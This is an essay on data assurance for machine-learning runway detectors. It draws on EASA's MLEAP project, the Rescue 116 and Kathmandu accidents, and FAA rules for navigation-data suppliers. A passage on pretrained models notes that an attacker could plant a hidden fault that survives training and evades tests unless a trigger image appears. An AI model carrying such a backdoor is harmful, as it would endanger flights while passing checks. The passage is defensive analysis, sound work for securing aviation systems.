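Engineers usually call a scene an edge case if one parameter is near its limit and a corner case if several are. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses categories of data to work out what a model must handle and what the surrounding system may have to do, with an aircraft's flight envelope as its example. If eight parameters are each divided into five bands, only 3⁸ = 6,561 of the 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, fewer than 2 percent, keep every parameter out of its two outermost bands. The rest are edge or corner cases.

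Most of those extreme combinations are rare in flight, so a dataset that covers them evenly will not be representative. The developer can correct for this when calculating the overall failure rate:

P(failure) = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the failure rate in condition k and wₖ is the share of real approaches flown in that condition. Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 100 approaches in mist and 1 in 10,000 in clear air. If 2 percent of approaches are misty, the overall rate is about 3 in 10,000. If 10 percent are misty, it is about 11 in 10,000. No check of the images can settle which figure is right, because the share of misty approaches has to come from weather and traffic records.

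### EASA's test of the available methods

EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project partly to find out whether developers could measure a dataset's completeness and representativeness. For the project, Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed more than 80 sources. They identified over fifteen factors that affect the two qualities, including the model's architecture, the intended level of autonomy and how people label the data.

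The MLEAP Consortium tested methods for assessing datasets. Ideally each would measure a single factor, but none could isolate even a small group of factors. The consortium concluded that the methods "remain fuzzy" and need expert interpretation. It found that comparing two datasets is easier than judging one by itself. Whether a dataset adequately represents the real world "remains an open challenge", because an objective answer requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data are meant to represent.

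One experiment used Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool, to check photographs of damaged aircraft. The training set had 3,659 images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. Cleanlab found that about 8 percent of the dent images were blurry and that two of the lightning images were near-copies. It also flagged three correct labels as wrong, but this test was unfair because the model had already trained on those images.

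The consortium then used principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers so that similar images appear close together on a plot. The dents formed a fairly even cloud, while the lightning strikes formed a tight cluster and some widely scattered points. Perhaps lightning damage varies little and the sample was unrepresentative, or perhaps it varies a great deal and the sample covered only a fraction of it. The plot could not show which explanation was right, because an empty area could mean either that no such damage exists or that nobody has photographed it.

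After the team added altered copies of the existing images, the lightning strikes formed a clear trend in the plot, and the consortium thought the additions had helped. They may well have helped the model, but the new plot is weak evidence that the dataset is complete, because no one had photographed another lightning strike.

The consortium was still encouraged, and dismissed few of the methods. It recommends using the ODD to specify the data before training, then using the trained model's mistakes to improve the data. Another of its test cases, the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, avoids much of the difficulty because its network has to reproduce lookup tables, whose entries an engineer can count.

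### What a list of parameters leaves out

A runway scene also contains objects and patterns that have no natural scale. Cappi and colleagues sort these by how they should affect a detector:

| Role in recognising a runway | Examples | What the data need |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Four-sided outline, clear edges, main markings | Clear examples at every distance where the feature is visible |
| Helpful but optional | Control tower, taxiways, tyre marks | Runways with and without them |
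| Irrelevant | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, water | Enough variety that the model cannot rely on them |
| Evidence of something else | Cars and a central barrier on a motorway | Images of roads that resemble runways |

The last column is an inference from how the group describes each role. Tyre marks show why the sorting helps. People use them to spot a runway, perhaps without realising it. A detector that depended on them could score well on a dataset that covered every distance, angle and light level, yet miss a newly resurfaced runway because it has no tyre marks.

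The group expects to find some of these features only by studying the model. Explanation tools can indicate which parts of an image influenced a correct detection. False detections can keep extending the list of things that resemble a runway, but only with things that have already appeared in some image.

A rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how incomplete a dataset is. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If people sorted 10,000 approaches into kinds of scene and found 12 kinds that occurred only once, the next approach would have about a 1 in 830 chance of being a new kind. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100,000 could require, for example, 300,000 approaches with only three kinds that occurred once. The rule assumes that approaches are independent, and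 the estimate depends on how finely people sort the scenes. They may also group together scenes that look very different on camera.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Software can fill a gap with rendered images once someone has specified it by position, angle or light. At one image a second, a program could render all 390,625 combinations in four and a half days. It is harder to show that a rendered scene of low sun and mist tests the same thing as a real one.

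The 2026 tests by Bougacha and colleagues give reason for caution about filling gaps with synthetic images, because a detector can learn the look of the tool that made them. If one simulator supplies all the missing images of mist, the model may learn only how that simulator draws mist. Using several tools helps, but the images are all still synthetic.

Data from real flights has gaps too, because the weather and the sun's position hardly change during an approach, even though distance and angle do. The 38 real approaches in the *Keyline Detection with YOLO* test could include at most 38 combinations of airport, light and weather, however many pictures the camera took.

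A developer could learn more from real flights by pairing their images with synthetic ones. Cappi and colleagues recreated a frame from a real landing in both Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, and found that the runway's surroundings strongly resembled the real ones, although the weather differed. A developer could do the same for hundreds of frames, using the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. If the detector misplaced a runway corner by 1 pixel in the synthetic images and 3 pixels in the real ones, the difference would indicate how much the synthetic images leave out.

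But pairing requires a real image, and synthetic images are most needed where no real image exists. A developer might show that synthetic light haze is realistic but have to assume that synthetic dense haze is too. This is a reason to use synthetic images more freely for training than for testing, because a test on real images may reveal any harm done by an unrealistic training image, whereas an unrealistic test image can hide a failure.

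### The island missing from the terrain database

Stored data can have unnoticed gaps too. In the early hours of 14 March 2017, the Irish Coast Guard helicopter Rescue 116 was preparing to approach Blacksod, on Ireland's west coast, to refuel. Flying 200 feet above the sea, it struck Black Rock, an island 9 nautical miles west of Blacksod, and all four crew members died. The Irish Air Accident Investigation Unit's *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021) confirms that the databases in the helicopter's terrain-warning system contained neither the island nor its lighthouse.

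During the descent, the commander asked the co-pilot to confirm that the way ahead was clear on radar and on the warning system, and he replied that it was, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The phantom menace*. Other maps also omitted Black Rock. When investigators flew in another of the operator's helicopters, its moving map ended before the rock and displayed the waypoint there on a blank white margin. A map on the rear crew's laptop showed plain blue water. Nobody could tell that blue from open sea, whereas a white margin at least looks like missing data.

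The detail on the laptop map ended about 4 kilometres east of Black Rock. Ireland's national mapping agency had supplied the map for use inland. In 2012 the operator had checked that test points and the helicopter's position appeared in the right places on it. These were sensible checks of accuracy, but a map that omitted Black Rock could still pass them.

Honeywell, which made the warning system, told investigators that its supplier had derived the terrain data from digitised topographic maps and that the data did not include Black Rock. The aviation magazine Vertical reported that some alternative datasets included the island but showed it as much too low. Two months after the accident, Garmin warned in *TAWS/Terrain alerts near Blackrock Island, Ireland* (2017) that its own terrain database also misrepresented elevations there. It is unclear whether the two companies' data had a common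 origin. Either way, comparing two commercial databases might not have exposed the fault.

A terrain grid normally has a height for every cell, so the database probably recorded Black Rock as sea level. An engineer could call that an inaccurate height or a missing island. The file would pass an integrity check either way, because the supplier sent it without the island. Processing it at data process assurance level (DPAL) 1 would have guarded more rigorously against changes to the data, so the error would have remained.

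The database may even have been complete by its own rules. According to Flight Safety Australia, the chief investigator, Jurgen Whyte, told the inquest that the warning system was meant mainly for airports and high terrain, and that an island less than 100 metres high would not have been included anyway. Black Rock is about 80 metres high, but the helicopter's operator was using the system at low level over the sea, where an island of that height is a hazard. A dataset can satisfy its specification and still lack what a particular flight needs, as with the runway images restricted to clear daylight.

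The island's absence from the database was only one of many causes. The final report described an organisational accident. The operator's route guide listed the lighthouse, but the pilots did not mention it in their briefing. Even if the database had contained the island, an automatic warning might have come too late. The crew had selected a low-altitude mode that shortens the system's look-ahead distance. That distance shrinks further below 100 knots and reaches zero at 70, and the helicopter was flying at 77. With the island in the database, though, the display might have shown ground where the co-pilot saw none.

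According to the Air Accident Investigation Unit, such a gap could last because only one operator used the route past Black Rock, whereas many airlines fly into the same airports and somebody is likely to notice and report an error there. One of the operator's pilots did notice in June 2013 that the lighthouse was missing and emailed colleagues. Later that month, a pilot told the manufacturer that some local islands and lighthouses were not in the database. The manufacturer opened an inquiry and closed it in 2015 without taking action, according to *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash* (Parsons, 2021).

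Finding a missing value requires a second source that contains it. The operator in this case already had one. Its route guide gave the lighthouse's height as 310 feet, where the terrain data had no island. A simple program could have compared every obstacle in the route guides with the terrain database and listed the disagreements.

Developers of runway detectors could do something similar with records kept for other purposes. For example, they could take the weather reports for every approach an airline flew in a year, work out the sun's elevation for each, and list the combinations that never occur in their images. This would show if the dataset had no wet runways at dusk, but not if it lacked glare from a newly built glass terminal, because weather observers don't report such glare.

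## Does an approved process vouch for the data?

Regulators approve a supplier's process for handling terrain or navigation data, but they don't check every value in the database. The supplier applies that process to each new edition. If the data a supplier receives are missing an island, the supplier can follow its approved process faithfully and still deliver a database without the island.

### What a letter of acceptance covers

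Aircraft have relied on navigation databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no way to oversee the suppliers until 2005, when it introduced letters of acceptance. A letter confirms that a supplier's process meets the FAA's objectives, which today means complying with DO-200B.

A Type 1 letter suits a company that compiles data without particular equipment in mind. Such a company usually sells to avionics manufacturers, and it is not allowed to supply an airline with data to load directly into an aircraft. A Type 2 letter also covers the data's compatibility with equipment, but only the equipment listed in the letter. Its holder has to show, for example by testing samples, that the data quality requirements (DQRs) suit what that equipment does.

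The FAA says it evaluates requirements and processes so that suppliers don't have to verify "the vast amount of data in a database". A person checking one height per second would need about 450 eight-hour days to check a single one-arc-second terrain tile. Software can compare the tile with its source much faster, but this comparison doesn't show whether the source is right.

Suppliers must audit themselves against all the objectives at least once a year and report major failures to the FAA. The FAA may also audit suppliers, at intervals that depend partly on how well their own audits seem to work. Suppliers need the FAA's acceptance before making major changes to the process.

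Each database comes with a release statement, which the airline must review before loading the data. The statement gives the status of the letter, any departures from the agreed requirements and any changes the supplier has made. Jeppesen, a large supplier of navigation data, combines official documents from more than 200 countries and corrects errors in them where it can. Jeppesen ForeFlight's *Jeppesen NavData 2609 Modified Data Report* (2026), which covers the edition that took effect on 3 September, lists no such corrections. An airline can conclude that Jeppesen had no changes to report, but not that the official documents were free of errors.

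The airline remains responsible for using data that are good enough, although the FAA says buying from an approved supplier can partly meet this duty. Regulators may not be involved at all. The Irish Times' *Aviation authority asks pilots to help correct charts* reports that, after the Rescue 116 crash, the Irish Aviation Authority said it had no role in the data in terrain-warning systems because the data were a matter of contract between the operator and the system's provider.

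### How many errors get through?

The best-documented weaknesses are in the earlier part of the chain, where national services publish data. EUROCONTROL's draft *CHAIN Preliminary Safety Case* (2006) found it unclear whether any of these services had shown that it met the integrity targets. Copying data by hand introduced many errors. Some faults, such as an error affecting an airport's whole dataset, were very unlikely to be detected later.

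The European Commission (2010) also found that published data did not always meet accuracy and integrity requirements. EASA's *Technical requirements and operational procedures for aeronautical information services* (2016) still attributed errors and inconsistencies to paper-based practices, though it said that past safety events had not directly prompted its proposed rules. An ICAO presentation put the error rate of the best human processes at about 1 in 1,000, which is good enough only for routine data.

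None of these documents gives a measured error rate, and DO-200B does not apply to governments as publishers. Figures for commercial suppliers are even scarcer. In an advertisement, Jeppesen (2020) reported error alerts for an average of 0.06 percent of the airports it maintained for instrument flying, and said that two unnamed competitors had 3.5 and 13.7 times more errors. The comparison excludes alerts caused by late official data. It also includes only errors that somebody found, so a supplier that searches harder may look worse. If the figures are fair and the competitors were also approved, approved suppliers can differ greatly in quality.

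Individual alerts show what sort of errors get through. On 20 January 2025, Jeppesen's *Notices & Alerts* (2025) warned that five departure procedures for runway 05L at Wuhan contained the wrong waypoint. Judging by its name, the waypoint belonged to the parallel runway, and it was about 360 metres from the correct one. Jeppesen told customers not to use the procedures and promised corrected data for 20 February. The alert came three days before the faulty data took effect, so in this case the reporting system worked.

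It is unclear whether letters of acceptance have reduced errors, because nobody seems to have published comparable rates from before and after 2005. EUROCONTROL expected regulating processes to increase confidence in the data, but did not count on it to make errors less likely. It also worried that users might check less as their confidence grew. Suppose governments publish 100 errors and later checks catch 90, so ten reach aircraft. If governments halve their errors but later checks then catch only 70 percent, 15 reach aircraft. Experts at EUROCONTROL's workshop thought checking had not yet slackened, but EUROCONTROL wanted it monitored.

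### The runway threshold at Kathmandu

On 4 March 2015 a Turkish Airlines A330 landed partly off the runway at Kathmandu in fog. The nose gear collapsed, but everyone survived. The aircraft had followed an approach from its navigation database, which had the runway threshold in the wrong place.

The Government of Nepal's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Accident of TC-JOC, A330-303* traces the error to a plan to move the threshold 120 metres north. The coordinates that Nepal's aviation authority published in January for the new position were about 26 metres left of the centreline. A corrected notice later that month kept the same coordinates. On 4 February, the day before the change was due, the authority postponed it. The deadline for the next database edition had already passed, so the database providers included the new threshold even though the real one never moved.

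The authority had published the earlier threshold to a thousandth of an arc-second and the new one only to a whole arc-second. The airline offered this as an explanation, but rounding to the nearest arc-second can move a point at Kathmandu by at most about 21 metres, so there must have been another mistake. Someone may have dropped the decimals instead of rounding them.

The aircraft touched down about 27 metres left of the centreline, with its right main wheels 21.6 metres out and its left ones 32.1 metres out. It had followed the path in its faulty database almost perfectly. Two days earlier, another Turkish Airlines crew had reported that the navigation readings were correct but the aircraft was too high and to the left of the runway. The instruments measured the aircraft's distance from the stored path, so they could not reveal an error in the path itself. According to *A333, Kathmandu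 Nepal, 2015*, the airline had been flying with the wrong threshold for almost a month before anyone reported it.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 TC-JOC, Wednesday 4 March 2015* gives the official cause as the crew's decision to continue without an adequate view of the runway, not the database. With a clear view, the pilots could have corrected the error or gone around. An aircraft that lands without pilots would have no such safeguard unless its designers provided one.

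A supplier could have complied with DO-200B and still delivered the wrong coordinates for this threshold, because they were the official data. Charts from two competing publishers, Lido and Jeppesen, still showed the error in the next edition, so comparing them would not have exposed it. A simple geometric check would have exposed it, because a threshold should lie on the line between the runway's two ends.

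The cancellation also depended on someone acting on a notice. IATA considers such notices a weak safeguard against outdated terrain-warning data, because crews receive so many that they may miss something important.

### Where training data come from

Training data often have no official source at all. Each kind has a different counterpart in the aeronautical data chain:

| Source | Nearest counterpart | What the developer still has to check |
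|---|---|---|
| Official runway survey | Authoritative source | Whether the survey matches the runway in the images |
| Developer's own flights | The surveyor who originates data | Calibration, position logs and labels |
| Labelling contractor | A company that processes data on a supplier's behalf | The labels and the contractor's working methods |
| Simulator or virtual globe | Unapproved supplier | Runway positions, processing and realism |
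| Pretrained model | None | Faults inherited from images the developer may never have seen |

Only the survey could reduce the validation that DO-200B requires of the developer. A developer could therefore copy the whole system of letters and still miss its main convenience, which is that each company can rely on checks made earlier in the chain.

The FAA's rule on outsourcing would apply to labelling more easily. A company with a Type 2 letter may have another organisation process its data, but it must control the processes and have access to the records. A developer would therefore have to write the labelling instructions, know who labelled each image and be able to inspect the contractor's work. A contractor that passed images to anonymous workers would struggle to comply.

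Simulator makers and owners of satellite images have less reason to cooperate, since aviation is a small part of their business. Europe had a similar problem after the Commission extended data-quality duties to organisations such as surveyors and geodetic institutes. EASA reported a risk that some would stop contributing, and some air navigation providers put their own costs at 10 to 20 million euros. In response, EASA proposed letting organisations choose their own technical methods as long as they met the required performance.

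Pretrained models are harder to fit into such a system. Developers often start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of web photographs, then train it further on runway images. It needs fewer of these because it has already learned to recognise edges and shapes. But the developers may have no list of the original photographs or record of who labelled or altered them.

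Developers use these starting parameters instead of random numbers because they influence the finished model, so their history matters even if that model performs well in tests. If an attacker had planted a hidden fault, it might survive the later training, and an ordinary test would miss it unless a test image happened to trigger it. Marking the web photographs as Level 4 data would not solve the problem, because after training nobody can separate their influence from that of the runway images.

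A developer could instead pretrain on a documented collection, or train a second detector from random starting values on runway images alone. If the second detector performed almost as well, the developer could use it and avoid the question of where the web photographs came from. If it did much worse, the developer would know how much performance it would lose by requiring data with a documented history.

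### Updating a database and retraining a model

Navigation databases get a new edition every 28 days. Without a letter or another accepted arrangement, the FAA treats an update that could affect safety as a change to the approved design. It doesn't expect approving databases individually to work well when they need updating more than once a year. EASA likewise recommends certifying the supplier so that manufacturers don't have to seek approval for each update.

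This is reasonable because the software that reads the data stays the same. The DQRs define what data it can handle, and the manufacturer has shown that these requirements suit the software's function. If a supplier adds an airport, a simple file comparison can prove that the coordinates for Toulouse have not changed.

If a developer adds 2,000 images of one resurfaced runway and retrains a detector, nearly every parameter may change. A file comparison would show that the models differ, but not whether the new one still finds the runway at Toulouse. Writing DQRs for the parameters can't guarantee good behaviour either, because a good detector and a useless one can have the same number of parameters in the same format and range.

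A plan agreed in advance could make retraining easier to approve. The FAA's letters already allow something similar. Suppliers make minor changes to their processes under agreed procedures and need prior acceptance only for major ones. The US Food and Drug Administration also accepts such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. For a runway detector, the plan might fix the network's design, the permitted data sources, the labelling method and the tests that each new version must pass. Any change outside the plan would need new approval.

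The tests would have to check for new failures as well as measure the overall failure rate. Suppose the old detector fails on 30 of 10,000 test landings and the new one on 20. The new one might have fixed 22 of the old failures and introduced 12 others. If all 12 are at Toulouse, the detector has improved on average but become worse there. The plan should therefore set failure limits for individual airports and conditions.

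A regression test set, which developers run again after every change, saves labelling work because the images already have labels. At ten images a second, a computer could run one image from each of 300,000 landings in about eight hours. But repeated use weakens the evidence. A detector that fails on 1 landing in 100,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300,000. If a developer tried 20 versions with this failure rate, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64 percent. Versions trained on similar data tend to fail on the same images, so the actual chance would probably be lower. Still, someone has to count the attempts, and the developer periodically needs new test images.

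*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on published work and interviews with experts, proposes continuing the assurance after a system enters service, with oversight of any retraining. Operators would watch for drift, meaning the inputs or outputs no longer resemble those from development. But counting failures would reveal drift slowly. If a fleet makes 200 camera-guided landings a day and its failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would still average one failure every 50 days. Changes in image brightness would show up sooner, though they may be harmless. Monitoring can lead a developer to retrain a model, but it can't show the new version is safe.

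Regulators have not gone far in this direction. Because EASA and the draft joint standard accept only frozen models, each retrained version would presumably need approval as a software change. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes practical guidance for once a model is in service as vague or left to developers and operators. It is unclear whether the FAA or EASA has accepted a retraining plan for any airborne model.

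### Faults that only records reveal

Supporters of a data standard can accept all these limits and still argue that developers need the record-keeping it requires. The FAA would rather judge the deployed model than the process behind it, but its tests also depend on data, and some faults in those data don't show up in the test results.

If a developer had used the withdrawn Kathmandu coordinates to label both training and test images, a detector that had learned the wrong position for the runway threshold could still score well. A record of the coordinates used for each label would let the developer find the affected images as soon as Nepal cancelled the change. Otherwise, the developer might not realise that the cancellation was relevant to the detector.

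Records also help when near-copies of training images end up in the test set. Suppose a detector fails on 2 percent of new images but never on near-copies, which make up a quarter of the test set. The test will then show a failure rate of 1.5 percent. Rerunning the test would give the same result, but flight records could show that the near-copies and the training images came from the same approach.

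Developers also need security, because tests could easily miss a fault that an attacker planted. The FAA requires data suppliers to make sure data come from known sources and to prevent unauthorised access to data and tools. A developer could apply the same rules to images, labels and training software. These precautions offer less protection if the developer starts with a pretrained model of unknown origin.

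Release statements would also be useful for datasets. One for runway images could list the conditions the images don't cover, the images the developer removed or altered, and the survey used for each set of labels. A later buyer would know about a gap in the night images before training a detector for night landings. Developers who follow the JARVIS recommendations would already have much of this information.

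Error alerts would be harder to act on for a learned model. When Jeppesen found the wrong waypoint at Wuhan, airlines could stop using five departures and keep using the rest of the database. If a supplier reports wrong labels for one airport, avoiding that airport may not be enough, because the model uses the same parameters for landings everywhere else. The operator might have to suspend camera-guided landings until the developer had measured the effect of the wrong labels or approved a retrained model for release, subject to the regulator's agreement.
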